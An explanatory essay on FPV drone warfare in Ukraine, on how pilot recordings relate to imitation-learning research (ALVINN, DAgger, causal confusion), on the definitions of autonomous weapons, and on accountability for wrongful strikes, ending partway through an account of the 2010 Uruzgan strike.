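# From recorded drone operators to autonomous weapons, and who is accountable

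## How a remotely flown weapon works and what it records

A remotely flown weapon is an armed aircraft with nobody on board. A person at a distance sees through its camera and sends it commands, which engineers call teleoperation. The most common type in the war in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies through goggles showing live video from its camera, often straight into the target. Russian and Ukrainian forces both began using FPV drones in battle in late 2022, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington. Oleksandra Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an interview study from the Australian Army's research centre, puts the number Ukraine used in 2025 at more than 200,000 a month on average.

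Because the pilot works through a video feed and a radio link, an army can record much of what the pilot sees and does. Armies and their suppliers now use such recordings to train software that takes over parts of the pilot's job. Public evidence of this is strong for software that recognises objects, but much weaker for software that steers the drone or chooses what to attack. The change matters for the old legal and ethical question of who answers for a wrongful killing, because a human pilot can at least be questioned.

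### One attack near Kupiansk

The Kyiv Independent's *‘He’s mine’* is an eyewitness account of a day in December 2024 with a Ukrainian drone crew near Kupiansk, in the Kharkiv region. The crew worked from a dugout less than two kilometres from Russian positions. One man commanded and navigated, another flew the drones, and a third armed them in a dugout next door.

The first attack of the day began when a reconnaissance team saw about six Russian infantrymen creeping through a snowy tree line and reported the sighting. The navigator acknowledged the task to his commander and used the soldiers' heat signatures to narrow down their position. Up to this point, the pilot had not seen the target and had only a location and other people's reports of what was there.

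The flight took about four minutes. A pilot sees a flat, compressed picture through the goggles and makes small corrections continuously, because FPV drones lack the built-in stabilisation of a commercial camera drone. The navigator, who was watching the same feed, recognised the first soldier among the trees and called out the soldier's position.

Recognition is often harder than that. The navigator told the reporter that some tree lines hold so many bodies that a crew cannot tell a corpse from a soldier playing dead. An operator with a live picture may also still attack the wrong people. *Doctrine vs Reality*, an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, summarises findings published by United Nations monitors in 2025 that FPV operators in Ukraine struck people on bicycles, in private cars, on public buses and in ambulances, although they could see them. The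 monitors thought some of these attacks might have been deliberate. The video alone may not show whether an operator misread the picture, or read it correctly and attacked anyway.

After recognizing a target, the crew must decide whether to attack or break off. The pilot near Kupiansk had little time to decide, because a stray branch could bring the drone down and hovering gave the soldier below a chance to shoot. The account describes no further request for permission. The order to deal with the group had come earlier, and the two people watching the feed chose which man to attack, when, and from what angle.

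With artillery, a trained observer identifies the target, checks it against the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when its soldiers may use weapons) and calls for fire, and the gun crew shoots where the observer directs. An article in The Cove argues that an FPV drone gives all of these roles to one person. That overstates the Kupiansk case, in which a reconnaissance team, a commander and a navigator also took part, and the same article reports that in some Ukrainian units a duty officer authorises each attack. But the argument is right about the last seconds, when only the pilot can turn the drone away, whatever anyone else has ordered.

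This pilot found a gap in the bushes and dived. The final second of video showed the soldier dropping to the ground with his back to the drone, then the picture cut out. A pilot doesn't see the result of his attack, so the crew checked the feed from a separate reconnaissance drone, which ran a few seconds behind. It showed no explosion because the munition had failed. Within two minutes a second drone was on its way to the same spot, and this time the reconnaissance feed showed a puff of grey smoke and the soldier lying still. The morning's attacks killed two of the six.

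Other crews use a second aircraft to check results. In *Inside the Deadly Game of Drone Warfare*, a report from Kherson, a pilot says a colleague's drone will trail his own to verify targets, find new ones and "record kills".

### What the flight leaves behind

An attack of this kind can produce several sorts of operator recording, meaning anything that somebody keeps from a teleoperated flight.

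| Recording | What it preserves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Video from the attacking drone | The pilot's view, until the picture cuts out | The result, and anything outside the frame |
| Video from a second drone | The strike from a distance, and its visible effect | How much the pilot could make out |
| Stick inputs | The commands the pilot sent | What prompted them |
| Telemetry (automatic readings such as position, height, speed and battery charge) | Where the drone was and how it moved | What was on the ground |
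| Radio and chat traffic | Orders, sightings and locations sent between teams | Talk inside the dugout |
| Strike report | The crew's own account of target and result | Whether that account is right |

Which of these records survive depends on the equipment and on the unit's habits. A log stored on a one-way drone is usually destroyed with it, so the lasting record is mostly what reached the ground, including any gaps. The opposing army may also have a copy. One of Molloy's interviewees explained that anyone who tuned a receiver to the frequency of an older analogue video link could watch the feed and work out what the drone was heading for. Digital links have made this much harder.

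Crews also have reasons to keep some recordings and not others. Later that day near Kupiansk, teams from several brigades went after the same two stranded armoured vehicles, and the Kyiv Independent describes them as competing for the coveted video of destroyed armour. Crews have less reason to keep video of an approach that a pilot called off. An archive built this way would hold many attacks and few examples of restraint, making it less useful for studying how pilots decide or for training software on their decisions.

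A flight recording usually lacks the briefing before the flight, the rules of engagement in force that day, and the operator's reasons. Some of this may exist on paper elsewhere, but it isn't stored with the video. The authorisation can be missing too. The Cove warns that where a force has no set procedure for who approves an FPV strike and how to record the approval, accountability falls by default on the pilot, typically the most junior and least legally trained person involved. The recording normally lacks the talk in the dugout as well. The Times' *Inside Ukraine’s deadly drone war* describes a "heated rush of words" as one-way drones go in, with a co-pilot urging the pilot on until the picture fizzles out.

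In another episode from the same day, a drone had wounded a Russian soldier in an open field. When the crew returned, he was lying on his back, still moving. The pilot struck him again and killed him. According to the reporter, the man could still have been evacuated and returned to the fight, and the commander did not want to risk that. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, forbids attacks on a fighter who is too badly wounded to defend himself and has stopped fighting. The man's condition therefore matters, as do what the crew could see of it and how they interpreted what they saw. The video provides evidence about his condition and what they could see, but their interpretation is public only because a journalist was there.

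### Recognising, steering and choosing

Armies have practical reasons to hand some of this work to software. *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026) cites interviewees in Ukraine who said that up to 80% of a mission's success depends on the pilot's skill. This estimate is common among people in the trade, though nobody appears to have measured it, and it explains the appeal of a drone that a less skilled soldier can use. Another reason is that radio jamming can cut the pilot off from the drone.

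The attack near Kupiansk involved three tasks that software might take over. The first is finding the soldier among the trees. Learned recognition is software trained to find and classify objects in images, and it usually draws a box on the screen with a label such as "tank". The second is flying the drone. Learned steering is software trained to produce the flight commands that the pilot would otherwise give. The third is deciding whom to attack, if anyone. Learned selection is software trained to make that decision.

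These three uses of software have very different consequences for accountability. Suppose a drone hits a farmer's tractor. If the software only recognised objects, a person looked at the box marked "tank", accepted the label and attacked. An investigator can ask whether that person had time to check, and whether anyone had warned the crew how often the labels were wrong. If the software only steered, a person chose a real tank and the drone went off course. The investigator then examines the guidance and whether it was reasonable to rely on it with a tractor so near. If the software selected the target, a person decided only to switch the weapon on in a certain place and for a certain time, not to attack the tractor or any other particular object. The investigator has to work back from that decision.

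Terminal guidance is automatic flight over the last stretch towards a target that a person has already picked. Much of what manufacturers sell under that name can work by keeping a chosen patch of the image in the centre of the frame, and engineers can write rules for that without training anything on recorded pilots. Target selection does not have to be learned either. If a recogniser that labels tanks is joined to a hand-written rule to attack the nearest one, the weapon selects its own targets, and an investigator can also question the programmer who wrote the rule.

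People commonly use the word "autonomous" for all of this. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a Washington think tank's study based on dozens of interviews, found that Ukraine has no formal definition of autonomy or of an autonomous weapon. Its military uses "autonomous systems" interchangeably with "unmanned systems", or for a drone with some automatic navigation or targeting. The study treats recognition and navigation as separate functions, which companies often develop as separate modules, and reports that people still made the decisions to attack. Contractors also often describe their products in whatever terms will win the contract, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). A headline about an autonomous drone may therefore refer to a drone with a better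 autopilot or to one that selects its own targets.

### Where two official definitions draw the line

Two stricter definitions depend on who selects the target. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, calls a weapon system autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and could stop. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

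The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, uses nearly the same words. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers a strike based on a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

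An FPV drone whose pilot marks a tank on the screen and lets software fly the last few hundred metres is not an autonomous weapon under either definition. The directive classes terminal guidance onto a selected target as semi-autonomous, provided the operator decides what to attack, and the ICRC excludes weapons whose autonomy is limited to navigation or to "locking on" to a target already defined. The Israeli Harpy, by contrast, is a drone from the early 1990s that detects radar emissions and attacks their source, so its operators need not pick out a particular radar. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the American definition, and it also fits the ICRC's. A weapon like the Harpy can be autonomous without having learned anything from recorded pilots.

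The two definitions differ on mines, which the ICRC counts as unsophisticated autonomous weapons and the directive leaves out of its scope. They differ more over the American allowance for "specific target groups". An operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks and leave the remaining decisions to the drones, but may not select a whole class of target, such as any tank of a given model. Just Security gives the example of a swarm launched at a formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then search for the individual tanks. Under the ICRC's wording, the weapon seems to be autonomous as soon as software picks out vehicles by their profile, because the operator no longer knows which of them it will strike.

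The American directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous ones by what their users intend, so some weapons fit both definitions. The Altius drones of the American company Anduril can reportedly carry out a whole mission unaided, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

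### Two uses for one recording

A drone recording can be used to train a machine and as evidence of what a person did. One flight can supply training examples for each of the three functions. An image of a tank labeled "tank" is an example for recognition. The same image paired with the pilot's stick movements is an example for steering, through imitation learning, which trains software to act as a demonstrator did. The scene paired with a record of whether the pilot attacked or turned away is an example for selection. Matlack and Gill recommend that armed forces manage the data from operator training so as to develop soldiers and systems together.

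An investigator needs the unedited recording of the whole flight, with the time, the place and the names of those involved. Engineers preparing training data don't need to keep any of that, so they can cut the flight into separate frames, discard the dull ones and mix the rest with frames from thousands of other flights. An army could therefore build an excellent training set and be unable to reconstruct any strike from it.

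The recordings leave out the pilot's reasons, which limits both uses. A pilot might approach a group of soldiers and veer off because the morning's briefing placed friendly troops in that tree line. The recording shows only the soldiers and the turn. An investigator can ask the pilot why, but software trained on the recording has only the picture and the turn, and it may associate the turn with the snow, the light or the angle of approach. If the software later attacks the wrong people, its training recordings can help explain the error, but they record decisions that other people made about other targets.

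## Teaching aircraft to fly from recorded pilots, 1989 to 2026

A recording of a pilot shows a turn but not the reason for it. Civilian researchers ran into this problem long before anyone flew FPV drones in battle. Since the late 1980s they have trained vans, model helicopters and small drones on examples of good steering, sometimes with money from the American military. Their work shows fairly precisely what a machine can learn from a recording of a pilot, and why many builders of self-flying drones now prefer other training methods.

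### Predicting the pilot's next command

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats flying as a prediction problem. Engineers split a recorded flight into moments and keep what the pilot could observe and the command the pilot gave at each one. They then fit a policy, the rule that turns an observation into a command, so that its commands match the pilot's as closely as possible.

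Wei, Ragbir and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-based Navigation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Orchards*, began this way with a small drone that flies between rows of fruit trees near Davis, California. Their pilot controlled only how fast the drone turned left or right, which makes the mathematics easy to follow. Write s for an observation (features of the camera image, plus the drone's attitude and velocity), a for the pilot's turn command on a scale from −1 to 1, and π(s) for the command the policy would give. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the average squared difference over all N recorded moments is as small as possible:

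minimise (1/N) × Σ [π(sᵢ) − aᵢ]²

If the pilot turned at 0.5 and the network proposes 0.3, that moment adds the squared difference, 0.04, to the sum. The formula does not include trees, collisions or the end of the row. The engineers assume that a network that agrees with a good pilot at each moment will also complete a good flight.

Minimizing squared error can produce a wrong command when two different commands are both right. If half the recorded flights pass a tree on the left and half on the right, the command with the smallest average squared error lies between them and steers the drone straight into the tree. Wei and colleagues found that recording full control of the drone gave inconsistent training results, because their pilot might fly above all the trees or fly very slowly. They therefore fixed the height and speed and recorded only the turning.

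### A van and a flight simulator

This history usually starts with ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The US Office of Naval Research and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, helped pay for it. The network in Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) took in a coarse 30-by-32-point camera picture and a laser range image, and chose among 45 steering directions. Pomerleau expected collecting enough real road pictures to be too laborious, so he wrote a program that drew artificial roads. He trained the network on 1,200 of these, each labelled with the correct steering direction, rather than on a human driver's example. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, in sunny autumn weather.

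Pomerleau already hoped to train the network on a person's driving, but he saw that a careful driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recording would contain no examples of getting back there after a mistake.

He solved this with geometry in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991). While a person drove, software made 14 shifted copies of each camera picture, seven to each side in quarter-metre steps, to show the road as it would look from a van that had strayed. It also corrected the driver's steering direction to suit each copy. Each real picture therefore gave 15 examples, 14 of which showed how to recover. About five minutes of driving at 4 miles an hour was enough to train the network, which then drove for as much as half a mile at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed.

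The method works because a road is more or less flat. In a forest, moving sideways changes which trees are hidden, and shifting the image cannot show what was behind a trunk.

In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) applied cloning to simulated aircraft. They modified a flight simulator to log a person's control actions, then fed the log to a program that searches for rules matching those actions. The program produced a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests that ends in a command. The researchers turned the tree into an autopilot and had it fly the simulated plane along a strict flight plan. Early autopilots of this kind could complete a flight, but their rules were hard to understand and they handled noise poorly.

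In *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* (2003), Isaac and Sammut had software learn the pilot's goals separately from the actions used to reach them, and it could then reuse the learned manoeuvres on a route that included new ones. Part of the difficulty was that logs pair each command with readings from the same instant, while the pilot is responding to earlier ones. Isaac and Sammut improved their results by allowing for this reaction time. If a pilot takes a fifth of a second to react, the matching picture in a 30-frame-per-second video is six frames earlier. Anyone training software to steer from FPV recordings would have to correct for that delay and for the delay of the radio link.

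### Helicopters that flew better than their pilot

Between 2006 and 2010 a group at Stanford University used recordings of pilots without copying their commands. For *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues recorded a pilot flying a radio-controlled helicopter. They used the flights to build a dynamics model, which predicts how the helicopter will move after a given command, and a reward function, which scores how well it is flying. A program then searched for the commands that would score best. The helicopter completed a forward flip, a sideways roll and two circling manoeuvres called funnels, none of which a real radio-controlled helicopter had done autonomously before.

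More complex stunts were harder because somebody had to specify the flight path. According to the technology magazine New Atlas, Abbeel and Coates tried writing the path by hand, which worked for novice-level flips and rolls but failed for complex stunts. Even a human expert doesn't fly the perfect path, so Coates, Abbeel and Ng, in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (2008), treated several imperfect flights of one routine as rough copies of a single intended path and estimated that path from all of them. The helicopter outperformed the expert's demonstrations in every case. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010), Abbeel, Coates and Ng report a wide range of aerobatic manoeuvres that no autonomous helicopter had performed before.

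A cloned policy contains no estimate of what the pilot was trying to do, so it reproduces the pilot's mistakes along with the skill. The Stanford method avoids this, but under conditions that are rare in war. The researchers had full records of the helicopter's movements and an expert willing to fly the same routine repeatedly. An aerobatic routine also has one ideal path that the pilot knows in advance, whereas an FPV pilot following a moving vehicle has to work out the path while flying.

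### Why small errors grow

Researchers who copied commands directly ran into the problem that Pomerleau foresaw. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes it for a drone in a forest. A competent pilot steers round trees early, so most of the recording shows straight flight with trees off to the side. The cloned policy is slightly less accurate, and eventually it gets closer to a tree in its path than the pilot ever did. The drone then needs a hard turn, but the recording contains no hard turns to learn from. The policy's own mistakes have caused distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use.

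Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the possible damage grows with the square of the flight's length. Take a flight of 200 commands, which lasts 20 seconds at ten commands a second. Score each step from 0 (fine) to 1 (as bad as possible), so that the worst possible flight costs 200. Suppose that on the pilot's own recordings the policy disagrees with the pilot once in a thousand steps. With T for the number of steps and ε for the error rate, the guarantee is

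cost of the policy ≤ cost of the pilot + T²ε

and the added term is 200 × 200 × 0.001 = 40.

The figure of 40 comes from the worst case. A flight along the pilot's route has an expected 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 disagreements. If all disagreements fall on the first step, one flight in five goes wrong immediately and stays wrong for all 200 steps, giving an average of 0.2 × 200 = 40 wrong steps per flight. Ross and Bagnell constructed an example that behaves like this, so nobody can lower the bound without further assumptions.

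In a less extreme case, each answer builds on the one before, and a single slip makes the later answers wrong until another slip happens to cancel it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula for such a task. With the same numbers, the formula still gives about 18 mistakes in 200 steps.

Now suppose the expert has also labelled the situations the policy gets itself into, so the policy errs in them once in a thousand steps. The added term becomes uTε, where u is the most that one wrong command can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the term is 1 × 200 × 0.001 = 0.2.

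| Where the error rate of 0.001 holds | Most that one wrong command can cost | Bound on the extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| In the situations the pilot recorded | The whole flight | 40 |
| In the situations the policy reaches | 1, because the expert could recover at once | 0.2 |
| In the situations the policy reaches | 200, because nobody could recover | 40 |

The gap between 40 and 0.2 therefore depends on whether the aircraft can recover from a mistake. Over an open field, a pilot can correct a wrong turn within a second or so, but two metres from a tree, one wrong command may end the flight, and the expert's labels then bring no improvement in this calculation. The middle row also assumes that a policy can be as accurate in the awkward situations it gets into as in the pilot's easy ones, which is harder to achieve. Finally, the calculation treats each command as either matching the pilot's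 or not, but a control stick moves continuously, so engineers need another way to measure how far off a command is.

These are also worst cases. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine point out in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) that careful engineering has made plain cloning work well on several practical problems. Real pilots wobble and correct themselves, as FPV pilots do constantly, so their recordings contain at least some small recoveries. Beginners' flights may contain more.

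### Asking the pilot again

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, as a way to collect the missing labels. A pilot flies first, and engineers train a policy on the recording as usual. The policy then flies the drone while the pilot watches and gives the correct command at each moment. The computer stores these commands without carrying them out. Engineers add them to the earlier data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat the process with that policy. After several rounds, they keep the policy that performs best.

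The formal guarantee is weaker than the 0.2 in the table. It replaces 0.001 with the error of the best single policy on the data from all rounds, which may be larger, and adds a constant. It also assumes unlimited flights in each round and a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to the length of the flight.

Three rounds were enough to make a clear difference in the forest. Ross and colleagues, also supported by the Office of Naval Research, used a 420-gram commercial drone that sent camera images over Wi-Fi to a computer on the ground. The drone flew forward on a light tether at a fixed speed and height, and the policy controlled only its movement to the left or right. This very simple policy multiplied each visual feature of the image, such as the direction of strong edges or the apparent motion of nearby objects, by a learned weight and added up the results.

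They trained one policy in a park with about one tree per 12 by 12 metres and another in dense woodland with about one per 3 by 3 metres. After the first round in the park, the drone sometimes flew into large trees in plain view, but by the third it rarely did. It covered about 50 metres between failures in the park and about 40 in the woodland, where it flew faster, at 1.5 metres per second. The human pilot flew over 220 metres in the park without a failure and about 80 metres between failures in the woodland. Over a total of 3.4 kilometres, the drone avoided more than 680 trees.

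The camera's narrow view caused many of the failures, because the drone would turn away from one tree and hit another that had left the camera's view. Thin branches and leaves caused a similar share. The training flights included few of them, and the pilot, looking at the same coarse picture, couldn't make them out either, so the pilot's labels couldn't teach the policy to avoid them.

Labelling was awkward because the pilot could not feel the drone respond and tended to turn too hard, and the next policy would start to copy these exaggerated turns. The researchers added an on-screen line showing roughly where each command would take the drone. They also let the pilot label the flight afterwards from video at a third of normal speed, because a person cannot react quickly enough to a machine's unexpected turns. When a crash looked likely, the pilot took over, so the data left out some of the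 most dangerous moments.

An archive of old flights, however large, cannot provide this kind of label because it contains only the situations that pilots got into. Somebody still has to fly the new policy and ask a pilot what it should have done.

### Copying the right action for the wrong reason

A policy can match the pilot's actions almost perfectly and still depend on the wrong cue, a problem called causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues illustrate it with two imaginary cars whose identical networks learn from the same driver. One network receives images of the whole windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both match the recorded driver well, but only the car with the covered dashboard drives properly on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the network whose images include it learns to brake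 only when the light is on, so it fails to brake for a pedestrian.

They reproduced the effect in simple simulated tasks and video games. In Pong, they printed the player's previous move as a small number in the corner of the screen. A network given the number predicted an expert's moves better than one without it on recordings neither had trained on, but it scored worse when it played the game.

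They also point to an earlier driving experiment by other researchers in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*, where choosing the network that better predicted recorded driving would have meant choosing the one that drove worse. That network received the car's recent path as well as the current view, while the other did not receive the path. On the simulated road, the network with the path covered 145 units of distance and needed 2.9 interventions on average, while the network without it covered 269 units and needed 1.3.

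*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, a 2020 paper, calls the most common form of this the copycat problem. A pilot's command is usually close to the one a moment earlier. A network that can work out the earlier command from a series of frames can therefore achieve a low error by repeating that command. It then does well through long stretches of steady flight but badly at the few moments when the pilot begins a turn.

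Pomerleau faced a small version of this problem in 1989. One of ALVINN's inputs indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous picture, and one of its outputs had to indicate the same for the current picture. Since the answer rarely changed, the network could have just copied the input to the output. Early in training, he set that input to random values so that the network had to use the picture of the road.

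De Haan and colleagues propose a more general remedy. They train one network that can work with any selection of its inputs switched off, then find the selection that gives the best behaviour, either by asking an expert what to do in well-chosen situations or by letting the policy act and scoring the result. This took far fewer expert queries than DAgger. DAgger can also help, because the learner eventually approaches a pedestrian with the brake light off and the expert labels that moment "brake". Both remedies require expert answers or trial runs of the policy in addition to the original recordings.

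The hardest case is a pilot who acts on something that the recording shows only indirectly. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) analyses policies that rely on such indirect signs, which can predict the expert very well in the training data and still fail when the link between the sign and its cause changes. For example, a pilot might turn away from a tree line because a morning briefing placed friendly troops there. A policy trained on the recording could learn to avoid the tree line and keep avoiding it after the troops have moved.

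### Video without the stick movements

All of these methods need the pilot's commands as well as the video, but many recordings contain only the video. Engineers can reconstruct the missing commands using a smaller set of flights for which they have both. They train a model on those flights to infer which command the pilot gave between two successive frames. They then run it over the remaining video and train a second model to predict the inferred commands from the video.

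The reconstruction is uncertain because video shows how a drone moved, not the pilot's commands. A gust of wind and a push on the stick can produce the same picture, and a heavier drone needs more throttle for the same climb. Scale is also ambiguous with a single camera, since slow flight past a nearby bush can resemble fast flight past a distant tree. Some of these problems matter less if the policy only chooses a direction and speed and an ordinary autopilot carries them out, as on the forest drone.

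Recordings without commands can also help train the part of the system that interprets images. Wei and colleagues used 110,551 orchard images, about two hours' worth, to train a network that reduces each image to 256 numbers. They then needed only about 35 minutes of human commands to train their policy.

In *Approximate Imitation Learning for Event-based Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments*, Messikommer, Xing and colleagues at the University of Zurich (2026) used an event camera, which registers changes in brightness instead of taking full pictures. They trained its vision network partly on recordings from a car, a walking robot and a drone. These recordings included distances to objects but no steering that their system could copy. Without them, a cloned policy's success rate in simulated flights fell from 80% to 30%. In both projects, the steering still came from a teacher.

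### Teachers that are not human

The teacher in Zurich was another program, run in a simulator that gave it the exact distance to every obstacle around it. Researchers call this privileged information, because a drone in flight would not have it. The student policy received only the event camera's output and the drone's own state, and it learned to give the same commands as the teacher. Using a program as the teacher removes most of the difficulties that Ross and colleagues had with their pilot, because a program can label any situation, including the last moment before a crash, and has no reaction time.

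Compounding error remains a problem when the teacher is a machine. A student that had only cloned the teacher's recorded flights succeeded in 80% of simulated forest flights, while one that had also practised in the simulator and received corrections succeeded in all of them. In denser forests the figures were 70% and 90%. There were only ten test forests at each density, so the gap amounts to a few flights, but the student that received corrections did better at both densities. The real drone reached 9.8 metres per second, more than six times the speed of the forest drone of 2012, though an outside system supplied its position.

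In *PILOT*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) also argue for computed teachers, because a policy trained by imitation can be only as good as its expert. Their teacher was an optimisation program that had the position of every obstacle, and the student performed about as well with less than a fifth of the computing. The drone maker Skydio also built a prototype that imitated its existing autopilot. According to *Imitation Learning in the Wild*, plain imitation did badly around tree branches. The engineers suspected that open sky offers so many safe paths that the model learned little from most examples. They then used the autopilot's scoring system to rate the new model's choices during training, with heavier penalties in crowded places. With this change, three hours of data were enough for lightly wooded ground.

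Reinforcement learning can do without a demonstrator. The policy tries out commands in a simulator, receives a score, and gradually shifts towards commands that score well. Researchers have long combined this with imitation of human pilots. Morales and Sammut's *Learning to Fly by Combining Reinforcement Learning with Behavioural Cloning* (2004) describes a learner that starts from human flight records and then explores.

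Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the human records with computed paths. At first they gave their policy an extra reward for staying near the best path. They later dropped it because going left or right round an obstacle can be equally good, and rewarding only one would mislead the policy. In simulation, the policy reached its goal in 992 of 1,000 flights at 1 metre per second and 878 of 1,000 at 6 metres per second. It then flew 650 metres in outdoor trials on a drone more than ten times as heavy as the simulated ones.

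The best-known success of this approach is in drone racing. Messikommer and colleagues describe a policy that beat world-champion pilots after training by reinforcement learning in simulation and later adjustments based on motion-capture data from real flights. Because the policy did not learn by imitating recorded pilots, human skill did not limit it. Racing also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because lap time provides a clear score. Steering towards a chosen point has a fairly clear score too, but someone would first have to define one for deciding whether a figure among the trees is a lawful target.

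### How far human demonstrations have spread

In October 2026, Eschmann and Loianno wrote in *HyperDrone* that imitation of human demonstrations has become a dominant method for robots that handle objects or walk, but "has not experienced comparable widespread adoption" in aerial autonomy. They name two main trends for small drones, imitating computed experts and using vision networks that other people have already trained on images from the internet.

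Eschmann and Loianno make this remark in the introduction to a paper about their own flight simulator, so they have a reason to favour simulation, and they don't base it on a count of published work. Still, the Zurich project, *PILOT* and the work of Dutta and colleagues all fit the description. Eschmann and Loianno's simulator can produce over two million images a second on one high-end graphics card, which helps explain why researchers would rather not send a pilot out to fly. Their real-world test was modest. The policy they trained only turned a small indoor drone towards a chosen view, while another policy kept it in the air.

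They also argue that the best way to reason about a trained policy is to examine its training data, because nobody can yet determine a neural network's behaviour from its internal numbers with any certainty. Others can examine the data if it comes from a simulator they can run, but the owners of large collections of real images usually keep them private. This bears on accountability because the same difficulty would apply to a steering policy that an army had trained on secret combat footage.

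The orchard drone is a recent exception to the trend. Wei and colleagues used human demonstrations partly because good simulators of farmland are scarce. They also adapted DAgger to suit a human teacher. Their pilot watched the policy fly and took over when it seemed headed for trouble, and only those interventions went into the new training data. The pilot could feel the drone respond to the controls, unlike the pilot in Ross and colleagues' work. The first demonstrations supplied 23,557 examples, and the next three rounds added 5,193, 2,507 and 630 as the pilot had to intervene less.

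After three rounds, the pilot had to step in for less than 10% of the time on average. With the same training, the policy needed less help than a version of the 2012 forest controller and an earlier neural network, although the difference from the neural network was significant only by a lenient test. The policy also flew without help along a row in a walnut orchard it had never seen. In a narrower almond orchard with denser leaves, the pilot sometimes had to step in.

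The result shows only that human demonstrations can teach a drone to turn away from branches while it flies at 0.6 metres per second, slower than a walk, and other software holds its height and speed. Learning may have been harder than it would be with FPV recordings. The Wi-Fi video link was unreliable among the trees, so the pilot did not fly through the drone's camera and may have reacted to things outside its view. An FPV pilot sees little besides the camera picture, so FPV recordings match what the pilot saw much more closely, though learning from them also requires a record of the stick inputs.

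## Who answered for remote strikes, and who would answer for a machine, 2001 to 2021

Long before armies trained software on FPV footage, American investigators used drone recordings to work out who had caused a wrongful strike. The United States began firing missiles from Predator drones during its invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. By 2010 a pilot, a camera operator and a team of intelligence analysts could watch the same people for hours from bases in America, and the military could keep the video and much of what they said to each other. These operations are therefore a good test of whether a human operator and a good record are enough to make somebody answer for a wrongful killing.

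### Four hours over Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, an American special forces team landed with Afghan soldiers and police near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, to look for a bomb factory. Intercepted radio traffic suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack them. A gunship spotted three vehicles a few miles to the north, and a Predator drone soon took over tracking them.

The Predator's pilot, camera operator and intelligence coordinator sat at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Video analysts known as screeners watched the same video in Florida and sent the crew typed messages. The pilot passed information by radio to an air controller in Khod, who stood beside the ground commander, an Army captain who could not see the vehicles. The vehicles carried more than 30 civilians who were travelling together for safety. They were from the Hazara minority, whom the Taliban have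 long persecuted.

*The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) follows the crew's conversation through the official transcript. The air controller had made up his mind before the Predator arrived. He told the gunship, "Those vehicles are bad," and said they would have to work on getting enough to engage. The rules of engagement allowed an attack if the people in the vehicles showed "hostile intent", so the crew looked for weapons. When the infrared camera showed cold patches on some of the men's chests, the pilot concluded that they had wrapped weapons in their clothes to hide them.

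At 5.37 the screeners reported at least one child. The camera operator swore and asked where. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but not rifles. He then told the controller about two "possible" children, although the screeners had not used that word.

Around seven o'clock the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The controller wondered whether they were trying to outflank his team or avoid a fight. The geographer Derek Gregory reconstructs the morning from the investigation file in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. He found that the chief screener had written to the crew, saying the vehicles were too far away to be flanking anyone. The pilot did not pass this on, and later told investigators that he thought it safer for the soldiers on the ground to keep the possibility of an attack open.

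At 7.38 the pilot reported 21 men and two possible children. The controller asked whether he meant teenagers or toddlers, and the camera operator guessed they were about 12. Within two minutes the pilot was calling them adolescents, and the controller had replied that a child of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous. Holder points out that the description had changed in those two minutes but nothing on the ground had.

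At about 8.45 two crewed Kiowa helicopters destroyed all three vehicles. The Predator did not fire. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the helicopter crews stopped shooting when one of them noticed brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children. The passengers had carried no weapons. Village elders counted 23 dead, while American investigators counted 15 or 16.

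### What the investigators could establish

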